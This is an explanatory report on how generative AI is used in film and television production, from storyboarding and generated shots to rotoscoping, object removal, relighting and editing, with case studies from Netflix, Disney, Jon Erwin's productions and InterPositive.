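The best-documented Disney example comes from its theme parks. In June 2026 Adobe (2026) announced it would make custom AI models for Walt Disney Imagineering, which designs the parks. One model turns rough hand-drawn sketches into finished concept art, and another tool turns the art into 3D prototypes, according to Axios' *Disney puts Adobe's AI to work in its parks* (2026). A film's art department could use the same steps. Disney also says its studio technology group is making previs more accessible to film-makers, but that could mean better 3D software without any generative AI.

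### Why planning is easy to adopt

Wrubel's explanation is that planning "doesn't directly affect the pixels that end up on screen". A storyboard frame can show where people and vehicles go even if someone in it has six fingers. In final footage, the same mistake would require a repair or another version of the shot. Planning images also don't need cinema resolution, and they can stay rough as long as everyone understands the shot. McKinsey's executives also cited lower technical complexity and less risk.

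Rights problems matter less for the same reason. If a model produces a gate that closely resembles one in another company's film, the production can discard the picture and build a different gate. Studios therefore have looser rules for drafts than for final footage. Disney's arrangement with Adobe reduces these problems further, because the custom model is trained on Disney's own characters. Axios sees the arrangement as a sign that Disney will use generative AI when it can control its intellectual property.

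This argument works much better for pictures than for lists and figures. The crew keeps the breakdown and the schedule and works from them every day. AI may be easy to adopt for these documents because a person can check the results, but an unchecked mistake costs money. Pictures aren't always discarded either. If the production designer closely copies a generated image of a gate, the flaws and rights problems that seemed harmless in the draft end up in the built set and on screen.

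### The designers' objection

On 2 June 2026, Martin Scorsese became an adviser to Black Forest Labs, the German company that makes the image model FLUX, and appeared in a video promoting its use in storyboarding. In a statement quoted in Jezebel's *Martin Scorsese Promotes Generative AI for Storyboarding* (2026), he said he had tested it on a scene and that it let the team move faster "without sacrificing quality or craft". The Next Web reported that he was using FLUX to storyboard his next film, *What Happens at Night*, but TheWrap's *Martin Scorsese Slammed by Art Directors Guild for AI Support* (2026) says it is unclear whether he did. TheWrap also reports that he met the company through an investment firm co-founded by his manager, so his endorsement isn't disinterested.

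A week later the Art Directors Guild accused Martin Scorsese of "turning his back on the human artists" who had helped make his films. The guild represents storyboard and concept artists as well as set and production designers (Kaye, *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for “Turning His Back” on Artists*, 2026). It complained that image models probably learned from its members' work without consent or payment. It also objected that his use of AI "circumvents the input" of artists and designers (quoted in Variety, *Art Directors Guild Slams Martin Scorsese for AI Partnership*, 2026).

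The complaint that AI images settle a film's look too early would apply even if every artist had been paid for the training data. A director can now have polished pictures of the whole film before anyone has hired a production designer. The producer may have used them to raise money, and the director may have looked at them for months. A designer who would have suggested a bare field instead of the gate in the pictures then has to argue against an image everyone is used to. A pencil sketch of the gate leaves the stone, light and period open, whereas an image model fills in every detail, including those the director never thought about.

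Scorsese answers that the pictures are a briefing, which shows his production designer, art designer and cinematographer what he has in mind "for them to build on". The director Eliza McNitt, who works with AI, similarly told an industry conference that the tools let her "communicate so much more clearly with my crew" (Loving, 2026, *AI Filmmakers Say Humans Need to Be Involved in Productions*). Directors, many of whom can't draw, have long briefed designers with paintings, photographs and clips from other people's films. Even a bad generated picture may be useful if it helps a director explain what is wrong with it.

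The briefing argument is stronger for designers than for storyboard artists. When a director brings pictures to a meeting, the production designer still has a set to design, but making those pictures was the storyboard artist's job. How well the argument holds for designers depends largely on when they join and whether they can still reject the images. Netflix could offer some evidence by publishing the exploratory pictures for *Billionaires' Bunker* alongside the final sets and costumes.

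## Generating shots, crowds and settings

Faults that are harmless in a storyboard matter in a finished film, where generated shots appear on a large screen beside camera footage. Directors and streaming companies have mostly used generated shots for things that are expensive or dangerous to film, such as collapsing buildings, battles, crowds and wide views of ancient cities.

### From noise to a finished shot

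Suppose the comedy about the funeral home opens with an aerial shot of the cemetery in the rain as the hearse crawls towards the gate. Filming this with a drone crew and a real hearse on a wet day would cost a lot for ten seconds of footage, so the director asks an AI artist to generate the shot. Companies keep many details of their video models secret, but most work in roughly the same way.

The artist writes a prompt describing the scene, the light and the camera's movement, and adds reference images, perhaps a photograph of the real gate and a still of the hearse from another scene. A language model converts the words into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. The artist often makes a still picture first, corrects it, and gives it to the video model as the opening frame. Vu Technologies (2025), which worked on the biblical series *House of David*, lists Runway's Gen-3 Alpha as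 the tool that turned still images into video.

The next step is compression. In high definition, each of the clip's 240 frames has about 2 million pixels, and each pixel needs three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the clip comes to about 1.5 billion numbers. Video models therefore work on a much smaller representation. In one common design, 16 numbers represent a block of video 8 pixels wide, 8 pixels high and 4 frames long, which originally took 768. That reduces the clip by a factor of 48, to about 31 million numbers. Little is lost, because wet grass in one frame looks much like wet grass in the next.

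To train the model, developers take real clips in this compressed form and add varying amounts of random noise, sometimes enough to erase the clip entirely. The model learns to estimate the noise from the noisy clip and a description of the original. Once trained, it can generate a clip from pure noise. It estimates the noise, the software subtracts part of that estimate, and the two steps repeat, often a few dozen times. Early rounds settle the large shapes, such as the path, the trees and the dark block of the hearse. Later rounds add puddles and umbrellas. The prompt and the reference images influence every round.

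Many video models work on the whole clip at once, which helps an object such as a hearse look the same in the last second as in the first. A new random starting point gives a different shot from the same prompt, so artists can generate 20 versions and choose one.

A decoder then expands the numbers into ordinary frames. It has to fill in detail that the compression left out, so the lettering on a distant gravestone may come out as nonsense. The frames may also be too small for a cinema. To enlarge a frame from 1,280 by 720 pixels to 3,840 by 2,160, a common size for 4K video, upscaling software has to produce nine pixels for every one it receives. Finally, a compositor fits the shot into the film, for example by replacing the bad lettering, adding the real hearse from other footage and matching the camera's grain.

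### Where generated shots fail

As in storyboards, an object such as a hearse may change between shots. Each new clip starts from new noise, so nothing carries over unless the artist supplies it again. In Google's video tool Flow, users can save a character and tag it in later prompts, according to TechYes. A production can also train a model on its own pictures. The team behind *Dear Upstairs Neighbors*, a Google DeepMind film shown at the Tribeca festival, used its concept art to train custom versions of Google's image and video models (Pulliam-Moore, 2026, *The future of Hollywood isn’t feeding prompts into vanilla gen AI models*). This gives a consistent style, but somebody has to draw the concept art first.

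Physics is another weakness. Video models learn how moving things look, but they aren't given physical facts such as an object's weight or how fast water falls. Semafor's *The new Hollywood* reports that the original version of OpenAI's Sora could barely run for 15 seconds without a visible glitch, but that models from 2025, such as Runway's Gen-4 and Google's Veo 3, were much better at reflections and moving water. TechYes reports that models have become better at physics since then. Crews avoid the remaining errors by keeping generated shots short, discarding the bad ones, or filming whatever has to move convincingly and generating only what surrounds it.

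Exact camera control is harder to get from words. "A slow move towards the gate" doesn't specify the speed, height or lens. That hardly matters for an aerial view. But if the generated cemetery has to fit behind a real actor, its camera movement must match the real camera's exactly, or her feet will appear to slide over the ground. Bryn Mooser, co-founder of the AI studio Asteria, complains in *Hollywood’s pivot to AI video has a prompting problem* that film-makers often need pixel-level control they can't get by typing. Asteria makes a separate model for each project, based on its own general model, Marey.

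Jon Erwin, the director of *Young Washington* and co-creator of *House of David*, controls camera movement by filming a real actor with a real camera first. The AI model then only has to follow the movement in the footage. In TheWrap's *‘House of David’ Showrunner Defends Using 5x More AI in Season 2*, he compares the method to puppetry, with the actor and camera as the hand and the digital world around them as the puppet.

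Upscaling makes a picture larger but doesn't give it more colours. Many AI tools produce 8-bit video, which has 256 levels each of red, green and blue, while a cinema camera that records 12 bits has 4,096. The difference is hard to see until a colourist brightens a dark sky and its smooth gradient breaks into bands. Artists can add grain to hide the bands, or generate the shot close to its final brightness so the colourist has little to change. Some newer models avoid most of the problem by producing files with more levels.

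Few productions use just one tool for all this work. For the first season of *House of David*, according to mxdwn, Erwin's team combined the AI tools Midjourney, Runway, Kling, Magnific and Topaz with conventional software such as Unreal Engine, Photoshop and Nuke, a compositing program. Erwin sorted the AI tools into image generators, video generators and upscalers. Using several tools also protects a production if a company withdraws one, as OpenAI did in March 2026 when it shut down Sora and ended a licensing deal with Disney.

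### Netflix's figures

The best-known claim about speed concerns the collapsing building in *The Eternaut* (*El Eternauta*). According to Netflix's *FQ2 2025 Earnings Call Transcripts* (2025), Ted Sarandos told investors in July 2025 that AI tools had completed the effects ten times faster than conventional tools could have. Eyeline, a group inside Netflix's effects company, made the effects with the series' creative team.

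The example is small. Sarandos called it both "a shot" and a "sequence", and PrimeTimer places it in a flashback montage near the end of the sixth episode. Sarandos said that a series on this budget couldn't have afforded conventional effects, so there was probably no conventional version to time, and the ten-fold figure must be an estimate. He didn't say how many days either version would take, so it's unclear whether the time saved would change a production's schedule.

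*The American Experiment*, a five-part documentary series, is a much larger example, with 17 minutes of AI-enhanced footage. Netflix (2026) claimed on its July earnings call that the footage took half the time and cost half as much. Sarandos was comparing it with "previous options", but didn't say what those were. They could have been conventional computer graphics or battles re-enacted by people in costume, which would cost very different amounts. "AI-enhanced" is also vague, because it could mean either a battle generated entirely by a model or a filmed one with extra smoke.

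Sarandos also said that the AI footage expanded the series in ways that wouldn't otherwise have been feasible. If so, Netflix didn't save half the cost of those scenes, because it wouldn't otherwise have made them. Suppose the battles would have cost $2m to make conventionally and cost $1m with AI. A producer who would have paid the $2m has saved $1m, but a producer who would have left the battles out has spent an extra $1m and got a fuller series. Both are good reasons to use AI. *Netflix used AI to produce 17 minutes of a documentary* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Sarandos expects Netflix will probably put its savings into more films and series anyway.

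The claimed gain in speed fell from ten times to two in a year, even though the models improved. The two figures may not be comparable, but one short shot is a poor guide to 17 minutes of footage, because an effects team can pick the shot that best suits a new tool. The 17 minutes probably include many shots that don't suit it.

Netflix has published much less about the Indian series *Glory* and *Brasil 70: A Saga do Tri*, a Brazilian series about the football team that won the 1970 World Cup. Its July letter to shareholders lists both beside *The American Experiment* and gives enhanced crowds, historical battles and establishing shots, which show the audience where a scene takes place, as examples of how it used AI. Netflix doesn't say which title used AI for what, though the battles were probably for the American documentary and the crowds for the football series. The letter gives no shot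 counts, times or costs for either series, so we can't tell from it how much AI helped.

Crowds and establishing shots are sensible places to start using AI because nobody in them speaks, most faces are too small to recognise, and the film usually moves on within seconds, before the faults become obvious. For a packed stadium, a crew could film a few hundred extras in one block of seats and have a model fill the rest. The older method copies the same extras into the empty seats, and an artist then has to make sure that viewers won't notice the repeats. AI may need fewer real extras than this method does.

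### *House of David*, *Moses* and *Young Washington*

Erwin has released more detail than Netflix, over three productions. *House of David* began on Amazon's Prime Video in 2025. TheWrap reports about 70 AI shots in its first season, and mxdwn reports 72. Allard School of Law's *Amazon Prime Video uses AI to bring epic scenes to life* cites a video in which Erwin discusses 73 AI shots out of 850 effects shots. By that count, more than 90% of the effects shots didn't use AI.

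For the second season of *House of David*, TheWrap reports between 350 and 400 AI-generated images. Miami Herald's *Why 'House of David' director thinks AI can save Hollywood jobs* gives 400 shots, up from 70. Either count implies about five-fold growth, although "image" and "shot" don't necessarily mean the same thing. Both figures seem to come from Erwin and his company, Wonder Project, so they don't independently confirm each other. No total of effects shots for the second season has been published, so it is impossible to tell whether AI had become the normal method or the season simply had more effects.

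The AI shots in the first season included a sequence about the origins of the giant Goliath, with angels, mountains and a stormy sky. *House of David Speeds Up VFX and Creates Photoreal Scenes*, a case study promoting Runway's software, says that the scene took a couple of weeks instead of the usual four to five months. It also says that this saved about five months, which is more than the difference between those figures. In the second season, AI produced battle scenes and crowds of thousands. Jeff Thomas, who directed two of the episodes, told the Miami Herald that each episode cost less than $5m, and compared this with the $12m to $15m that studios supposedly thought necessary. The higher figure is an opinion about what such a series should cost. Erwin declined to disclose the budget.

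Erwin went much further with *The Old Stories: Moses*, a three-part prequel released in May 2026. Ben Kingsley had a short gap between other jobs, so Erwin shot all three episodes in a week with a crew of 100 on a Los Angeles soundstage. He prepared the shoot in three weeks, according to TheWrap's *Hollywood’s AI Appetite Has Sped Up*. For the parting of the Red Sea, his team used models from Kling and Luma to make 18 versions of the water in less than an hour. This would usually take weeks, according to the Miami Herald. Kingsley could then react to a tidal wave on the LED screens around him instead of imagining one in front of a green screen.

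The set had room for only 20 extras, and AI added hundreds more people. Asked about the extras who lost work, Erwin said that the series wouldn't have existed without AI, so the right comparison was with no *Moses* at all. That may well be true of *Moses*, but the argument gets weaker as AI crowds become normal, because a studio could also hire 20 extras and generate the rest for a film that it would otherwise have made with 200.

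*Young Washington* was a more conventional film. The Economist described the setting for the film's torrent as a 50-foot trench, but in an interview with Variety, republished by Hiru News, Erwin called it a 50-foot pool that the crew had built in Ireland. The pool held water, but it wasn't cold. Erwin filmed close-ups of the actors there with a raft and artificial ice, and used generative AI to extend the pool into an icy river for the wider shots. This is much easier than adding water to a dry trench, because the model didn't have to generate the splashes around the actors' bodies, where bad physics would be most visible.

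According to Erwin, about 100 shots in the film used AI. The production employed five AI artists, an AI producer and one other crew member. Besides the river, the AI shots included landscapes and the firing of real cannons that the crew had rented. In another scene, AI altered footage of two Wonder Project employees in street clothes to turn them into British soldiers on horseback. Erwin had enough extras for the crowds and duplicated them with conventional effects. The documented benefit of using AI for the river is safety. Erwin also said it made the scene more affordable and saved the crew from leaving Ireland, but he gave no time or cost figures.

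The film got a middling 63% on the review site Rotten Tomatoes, and some people on social media blamed AI for effects they disliked. Erwin replied that some of those shots were conventional effects. If he is right, viewers can't always tell which bad shots came from a model, so complaints on social media are poor evidence about the quality of AI shots, as is a lack of complaints about shots nobody suspected were AI.

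### What a ten-second clip takes

Claims about AI's speed need care. The Economist's clip of the police arresting Tilly Norwood took four minutes to generate, compared with half a day to film on location. If half a day is six hours, the model was 90 times as fast, but the four minutes covered only one attempt. The table includes the work this comparison leaves out. Every number except the four minutes and the half day is an assumption.

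| Work included | Generated clip | Filmed clip | Advantage of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, against half a day on location | 4 minutes | 6 hours | 90 times |
| 19 more attempts (the half day already allows for several takes) | 1 hour 20 minutes | 6 hours | 4.5 times |
| An hour for reference images and selection, against 15 minutes to select a filmed take | 2 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 15 minutes | 2.7 times |
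| Three hours of repairs, upscaling and colour, against 30 minutes of colour | 5 hours 20 minutes | 6 hours 45 minutes | 1.3 times |

Different assumptions would change the result a lot. An artist who ran all 20 attempts at once would save over an hour of waiting. A difficult shot might need 100 attempts, which at four minutes each would take longer than the half day if run one after another.

The comparison is quite different in hours of labour. A location crew of 30, which is another assumption, would work a total of 180 hours in half a day, about 34 times the little over five hours that one AI artist would work. But a crew with actors, uniforms and a police car would be unlikely to stop after filming ten seconds. If it got four usable shots, each would take about 45 hours of labour, still more than eight times as much as the AI version. AI could therefore save a good deal of money on a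 shot without delivering it much sooner.

Eline van der Velden, who made the clip and estimated the half day, created Tilly Norwood and so has a commercial interest in a high figure for filming. But the gap between generating a shot and finishing it also appears in the publicity for *House of David*. Runway says its software brought scenes from the Goliath episode to life "in minutes", while the case study gives a couple of weeks for the finished scene. Both could be accurate if the minutes cover generating the clips and the weeks cover everything needed to turn them into a scene.

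### Studios built around AI

Netflix and Erwin mostly added generated images to productions with sets and cameras. Several new studios start with generated images, although some still film actors. Promise, a studio in Culver City, surrounded the actor Tori Thomas with a generated meadow for the horror film *Touch Grass*. According to eWeek's *AI Film Studios Are Challenging Hollywood’s Traditional Production Model* (2026), a Chinese model produced the background in real time, so the crew could change the location without building another set. Ron Howard and Brian Grazer's company, Imagine Entertainment, has set up an AI studio called Obsidian, where Howard is directing an animated film, *The Code*. Mooser's Asteria uses AI to generate crowds, extend the edges of shots, and make the drawings between an animator's main poses.

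The savings these companies quote are forecasts. George Strompolos, who runs Promise, estimates that films combining actors and AI could cost 20% to 50% less than conventional ones, and D Ryan Reeb of Obsidian puts the reduction at 30% to 40%. Neither man supports his figure with accounts from a finished film, and both need investors or customers to believe in cheaper production. Their estimates are still more modest than Erwin's claim that he can work three to five times faster and cut costs by more than 70%.

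*On This Day... 1776* is a series of short videos about the American Revolution, with photorealistic versions of Washington, Thomas Paine and Benjamin Franklin. Time magazine makes it with Primordial Soup, director Darren Aronofsky's AI studio, and the first episodes came out in January 2026, according to Ars Technica's *Why Darren Aronofsky thought an AI-generated historical docudrama was a good idea* (2026). A critic at Defector found that such videos looked convincing when paused, with believable pores, hair and clothes. In motion, details drifted between sharp and blurred, faces jumped from one expression to another, and bodies moved with a slight delay. The shots were very short and had little continuity.

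Several of these faults matter more in an AI-first production than in *Young Washington*, where a generated river appears for a few seconds between close-ups of real actors. An AI-first production relies on a generated Washington's face to hold the audience's attention in shot after shot. The criticism is of early 2026 models, so it may not apply to later ones.

Animation avoids part of the problem because viewers don't expect cartoon characters to have real people's faces. Masters of Scale's *OpenAI’s Critterz blowback* describes *Critterz*, directed by Nik Kleverov, as among the first AI-built feature films. Amazon also chose animation for its GenAI Creators' Fund, through which its cloud business and Amazon MGM offer creators AI tools and money. On 27 May 2026 the fund announced three series: *Cupcake & Friends*, *Love, Diana Music Hunters* and *Punky Duck*.

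Admirers of Jorge Gutierrez, who directed the popular animated film *The Book of Life*, were surprised that he was chosen to make *Punky Duck*. Gizmodo notes that he had criticised the use of generative AI in Hollywood. According to Bleeding Cool's *Jorge R. Gutierrez Cutting Ties with Amazon/AI Animation Program*, he saw the series as an experiment in keeping artists in control of the technology and a way to get an original idea approved quickly. Other artists were angry. The director Guillermo del Toro described his own animated film in a post as "Made by humans for humans", which Kotaku treats as a dig at Gutierrez. People made death threats against Gutierrez's family and, according to GeekTyrant's *Animator Jorge Gutiérrez Quickly Killed His Own Amazon Show After Death Threats*, published his private details. He withdrew from the series within days and apologised.

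TheWrap's *Jorge Gutierrez Drops Out of Amazon’s GenAI Series After Backlash* says that the three series were due to premiere later, so the public was reacting to the announcement and not to finished episodes. *Punky Duck* therefore provides no evidence about whether AI can make a good series. This opposition is awkward for a studio because better pictures wouldn't remove it. The threats may also have made other directors less willing to discuss their use of AI, which would make future evidence worse.

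### Cheaper films and the fear of slop

Erwin told The Economist that Hollywood has "unsustainable economics", in which huge costs make studios cautious and lead to endless sequels. He argues that if AI cuts the cost of a biblical epic to a third, a studio can approve one that it would otherwise refuse, and every approved production employs actors and a crew. He thinks this could bring work back to Los Angeles even if each production needs fewer people. His own career makes him hopeful, because he started in the 1990s with a $3,000 digital camera, when established film-makers used $300,000 film cameras and looked down on digital ones.

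Justine Bateman, a film-maker and prominent critic of AI, says Hollywood has no problem for AI to solve. In TheWrap's report she points out that the industry already has more workers than jobs, and says AI benefits only chief executives who want higher profit margins. Her objection only partly answers Erwin, who agrees that there are too few jobs but wants cheap production to create more. It exposes his assumption that studios will spend their savings on additional films. Sarandos expects Netflix to do so, but a studio under pressure from shareholders might keep the money.

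Other critics worry less about jobs than about "slop", low-quality material that AI makes cheaply and in bulk. Some of them cited crude Chinese microdramas, which increasingly use AI, as a warning to The Economist. An artist quoted by Fortune (2026) already sees obvious slop on billboards and calls generative AI "a symptom of a broader cultural and economic rot". Evan Shapiro, a television producer, is less worried because he thinks viewers will go on valuing good work. Even if he is right, viewers still have to find that work, and a small film without a marketing budget could easily go unnoticed.

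*House of David* gives Erwin some support. Its first season attracted more than 44 million viewers, so a modest number of AI shots didn't drive the audience away. But it doesn't show that viewers will accept a production that depends on AI throughout. *Moses* is a better test, and Religion Unplugged's *‘The Old Stories: Moses’ Offers Up A Biblical Epic With An Artificial Soul* criticized how Erwin carried it out. *Moses* also does little to support his argument about sequels, since it is a prequel to a hit series. Better evidence would be a studio using these tools to make an original film it had previously turned down because of the cost.

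## Repairing and editing filmed footage

Even a film with a hundred generated shots can consist mostly of filmed footage, which needs repairs when, for example, a stunt wire shows or the sun comes out halfway through a scene. Netflix's AI work in 2026 was concentrated in post-production, which includes such repairs. Some of the software only outlines what is already in the picture, but removing a wire may require generating the background behind it.

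### Rotoscoping by hand

In the funeral-home comedy, suppose the crew has filmed Ruth pushing the hearse at a real cemetery gate with a supermarket behind her, but the director wants a bare hillside there. To replace the supermarket, a compositor needs a matte, a greyscale image that goes with each frame. White marks the parts of the frame to keep, black marks the parts to replace with the hillside, and grey marks the parts where the two are mixed. A rotoscoping artist makes the matte.

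She first divides Ruth into perhaps 12 parts, such as the head, each forearm and the tails of the coat, because a single outline around the whole body would need redrawing whenever anything moved. She then draws an adjustable curve around each part. In a ten-second shot of 240 frames, she sets the curve by hand on key frames, say every eighth frame, and the software moves it evenly in between. She still has to set about 30 positions for each part, or 360 for Ruth alone.

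People don't move evenly, though. If Ruth's elbow is 400 pixels from the left of the picture in one key frame and 480 in the next, the software puts it at 440 in the frame halfway between them. If she slipped in the mud and her elbow was actually at 455 in that frame, the matte cuts off part of her sleeve or leaves a sliver of supermarket beside it. So the artist checks the frames in between and adds key frames where the curve no longer follows her outline.

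The edges also need grey values. For each pixel, compositing software calculates

new picture = *a* × foreground + (1 − *a*) × new background,

where *a* is the value of the matte, from 0 for all background to 1 for all Ruth. Take a pixel that is half hair and half supermarket wall, so that *a* is 0.5. If the hair has a brightness of 40 and the wall 200, the camera recorded 120. Against a dark hillside with a brightness of 20, the right answer is 30. But if the software treats the recorded 120 as the colour of the hair, the formula gives 70, and Ruth gets a pale halo. Somebody has to work out the hair's own colour as well as its outline.

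### Rotoscoping with a segmentation model

A segmentation model learns to outline things by training on pictures and clips in which people have already marked the outlines. To select Ruth, the artist clicks on her coat in the first frame. The model scores each pixel on how likely it is to belong to the same object, and marks those above a threshold. The artist can then click to add Ruth's hand if the model missed it, or to exclude the hearse's bumper if the model included it. Video models such as Meta's Segment Anything 2 store earlier frames and their outlines and compare each new frame with them, so the outline follows Ruth through the shot.

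*VOID* (Motamed, Harvey and colleagues, 2026), a Netflix research paper with Sofia University, used Segment Anything 2 to turn a few clicks into an outline of an object in each of 75 real videos. The outlines were binary, so each pixel was marked as either wholly part of the object or not part of it at all. That is good enough to tell another program what to delete, but a compositor also needs to know how much of each edge pixel the object covers.

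A binary outline works badly on hair because a wet strand can be thinner than a pixel. The outline either cuts off Ruth's loose strands or keeps bits of the supermarket between them. Motion blur causes the same problem on a larger scale. A film camera running at 24 frames a second usually exposes each frame for a 48th of a second. If Ruth's hand crosses the picture at 960 pixels a second, it smears across 20 pixels in every frame, and no hard outline can fit it. Other programs, called matting models, also estimate the greys, which mark pixels that are only partly covered. This helps with both hair and blur, but an artist often still has to repair the worst edges.

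Flicker is easy to miss on a paused frame. The model may put the edge of the coat two pixels further out in one frame and back again in the next, which makes the edge shimmer when the shot plays. Hand-drawn curves flicker less because the software moves them smoothly between key frames. The model can also lose track of Ruth. Her black coat is hard to separate from a black hearse, and if a mourner in black walks in front of her, the outline may follow the mourner.

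The artist can fix these errors with more clicks or draw curves for the difficult stretch. But even if the model gets 200 of the 240 frames right, she has to watch them all to find the 40 it got wrong. The model is therefore likely to save her a great deal of work on a shot of someone walking past a plain wall, and much less on the shot of Ruth in the rain.

### Green screens, wires and unwanted objects

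A green screen avoids most of the tracing. The crew films the actors in front of an evenly lit green cloth, and keying software uses the colour to make the matte. But the cloth also reflects green light onto skin and polished paint, which should stay solid, while a car's windows should let the new background through. An artist therefore usually needs different settings for each area, plus some rotoscoping. An AI keyer is trained on examples with known mattes, and can estimate the matte and the true colours together.

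The published praise for AI keyers is mostly anecdotal. A commenter on Slashdot says one of them, CorridorKey, handles transparency and is far faster and more accurate than almost any traditional tool. *How a tiny Star Trek film team is rethinking VFX with AI* (Dean, 2026) reports that the team, which is making an independent film, hopes AI will solve its green-screen problems.

An artist removes an object by masking it and filling the hole. Traditionally, the artist copies the background from a frame where the object was somewhere else, or from a separate shot of the empty set. If the camera never recorded what was behind the object, a generative model can generate a replacement.

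Removing an object from a shot means filling the hole it leaves and erasing its effects on the rest of the scene. If a winch cable pulls a hearse out of the mud, for example, an editor removing the cable must also remove its shadow and its reflection in the puddle. *EffectLearner* (2026) lists many such traces, including ripples, smoke, dust and changes in the light. Removal systems often leave them behind. *BeyondMasks* (2026) shows examples in which shadows on a fence and a trail of dust remain after the objects that caused them have been removed. Another removal method, described in *From Understanding to Erasing* (2026), may still be limited when objects physically affect one another.

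VOID was built to solve that last problem. If someone deletes the middle of a row of falling dominoes, older software leaves the later ones falling for no reason, whereas VOID keeps them standing. The user clicks on the object to remove. A vision-language model, which handles pictures as well as text, lists what else would change and marks roughly where those things would go. A video model then generates a new version of the clip. This first pass often bends or stretches objects that have to move differently, so a second pass uses noise that follows their predicted movement to help them keep their shape.

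Motamed and colleagues trained VOID on about 6,400 pairs of simulated videos, each pair showing the same scene with and without an object or person. In the main test, 25 people each compared seven edited versions of five clips and picked the best version of each. They chose VOID's in 81 of 125 cases (64.8%). Runway's commercial editing tool came second with 18.4%, although it was given a written description of what should happen. VOID won clearly on the kind of clip it was designed for, but its clips last only a few seconds, and the best of seven versions may still not be good enough for a cinema.

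Simpler removal software often suits wire removal better than VOID, which also removes an object's physical effects on the scene. If a stunt performer is hanging from a wire, the physically correct result of deleting it is that she falls, but the director wants her to stay in the air. VOID would be more useful if a crew member had stumbled into an actor's umbrella and the director wanted to remove both the crew member and the umbrella's wobble.

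### Changing the light and the frame

A colourist can brighten one side of an actor's face, but can't easily move the shadow to the other side. Relighting software tries to do this by estimating the shape and colour of each surface, then calculating how a new light would fall on it. But the camera records only the combined effect of surface and light. A brightness of 60 could come from a dark coat that reflects 20% of a light of strength 300, or from a paler one that reflects 60% of a light of strength 100. The software has to estimate which is more likely. If its estimate changes during the shot, the coat may seem to change colour as the actor walks.

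Cropping a shot to reframe it is simpler than widening it. Cropping to half the width and height leaves a quarter of the pixels, and upscaling software fills in the rest to restore the original resolution. Widening a shot requires a model to generate new imagery beyond the edges of the frame.

A model can also make a shot longer. Suppose the editor wants to hold on Nell's blank expression for another half-second after "Did that help?" Editors traditionally slow the shot down or freeze it, but a video model can generate another 12 frames. This is fairly safe if the shot shows a gate. If it shows a face, the model is generating part of the actor's performance, and a hint of a smile from Nell would ruin the joke.

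Mohsen Mousavi, a vice-president at Netflix's effects company Eyeline, told a conference in Turin that the company uses AI to change the lighting and even the camera position after an actor has performed a scene. According to Фильм Про's *«Не просто жмём кнопки»*, a Russian account of his talk, he also said that generative models can do 60 to 70% of the job and that the last 30% is what matters in film. The share of time saved could be smaller. If the part the models can do used to take three hours of a ten-hour job, doing it instantly would save only 30% of the time.

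Cinematographers also dislike late changes because they can lose control of how a shot looks. IBC's *Camerimage* (2026), a report from the Polish cinematography festival, warns that AI is gradually undermining the cinematographer's position as the author of the image. For example, a cinematographer might spend an hour lighting an actor so that half her face is dark. Months later, a producer who finds the shot gloomy can have it relit while the cinematographer is away on another film. Colourists could already do some of this, but AI relighting allows much bigger changes.

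### InterPositive

Ben Affleck founded InterPositive in 2022, after seeing early AI models fall short of what film-makers needed. The company was little known when Netflix announced the purchase on 5 March 2026. The Express Tribune's *Ben Affleck's AI venture lands $587m Netflix payday after surprise acquisition* (2026) reports a price of $587m, citing a securities filing. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million* (2026) had earlier reported that the owners would earn more if the company met performance targets.

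InterPositive had 16 employees (Follows, 2026, *What does the patent behind Netflix’s acquisition of Ben Affleck’s AI company actually do?*), so Netflix paid around $37m per employee. Netflix was probably also paying for Affleck's reputation. TheWrap argues that his credibility lets the company present itself as a safe place to try AI when many film-makers distrust the technology.

Most large video models learn from huge collections of existing material. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says his team instead filmed its own training footage on a soundstage, under conditions like those of a full production. The company says it used no public or copyright-protected material. A production then adds its dailies, the raw footage from each day of filming, to create what TheWrap calls a "mini-model" for that film. For the comedy, the dailies would include Ruth's coat,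 the hearse and the grey light at the gate. New images should then match the rest of the film better than those from a general model given only a written description.

The company received a related patent in December 2025. Follows read all 68 pages and found that it covers a system that learns to describe how a crew filmed a shot, including the lens, camera movement, camera angle and how much of the picture is in focus. These descriptions could help a generated background match the footage. For example, if the crew filmed Ruth with a long lens, the hillside behind her should look close and blurred. The patent doesn't show how well the product works.

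The tools are supposed to correct lighting, replace backgrounds, remove stunt wires, reframe pictures and supply shots the crew failed to get. They are not supposed to generate whole scenes or actors from a written prompt. In a video quoted by The Next Web (2026), Affleck says, "It's not about text-prompting or generating something from nothing," and adds that the models focus on film-making techniques "rather than performances".

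This distinction is less clear when the missing shot includes an actor. A generated close-up of Nell reacting to Ruth contains a performance, unlike one of a muddy wheel. Affleck says in TheWrap that the tool doesn't impose new reactions because it learns from "the character that the actor has already built". That may keep Nell in character, but someone still has to decide her expression in a shot the actor never performed. It also means that the production's own model learns from the actor's performance, regardless of what the original model learned on the soundstage.

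There is some evidence that film-makers have used InterPositive's technology, but very little detail. In March, Netflix's technology chief, Elizabeth Stone, told TheWrap that InterPositive wasn't yet "a fully complete and ready to go tool for every production". By then David Fincher had used it on a forthcoming film starring Brad Pitt, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Asianet Newsable. In October, Affleck said he had used AI "for lots of things" in *Animals*, the thriller he directed for Netflix. The A.V. Club's *Ben Affleck praises his "ethical" AI use in new film Animals* (2026) assumes that he used InterPositive's technology.

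*Animals* could be a very good test because it is a realistic story, without dragons or battles, about a mayoral candidate and his wife who have to raise a ransom for their kidnapped son. Ben Affleck said that AI let the production move faster, mostly in post-production, according to Фильм Про's *Бен Аффлек использовал ИИ в своём новом фильме*. But he refused to identify the shots, comparing himself to a magician who doesn't want to reveal a hidden rabbit before the show. That is a fair artistic reason, but nobody outside the production can tell whether AI salvaged an important scene or removed a few cables.

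### From raw footage to a finished cut

Affleck says his tools also improve the "editorial process". Supplying a missing shot helps an editor, but the editor still has to decide whether the scene needs it and where it should go.

Suppose the crew filmed the hearse scene from four positions, with six takes of 45 seconds from each. The editor gets 18 minutes of footage for 45 seconds of film. The work then divides roughly like this:

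| Step | What software can do | What assistants and editors still do |
|---|---|---|
| Transcribing | Turn speech into text linked to the exact moment in the recording | Correct names and lines that actors speak over one another |
| Logging | Label clips by character, shot size or camera movement | Note what is unusual about a take |
| Finding takes | Bring up every version of a line and flag poor focus | Choose the best performance |
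| First cut | Put takes in script order and cut to whoever is speaking | Decide whose face the audience should see |
| Refining | Make shorter or alternative versions | Set the rhythm and shape the performances with the director |

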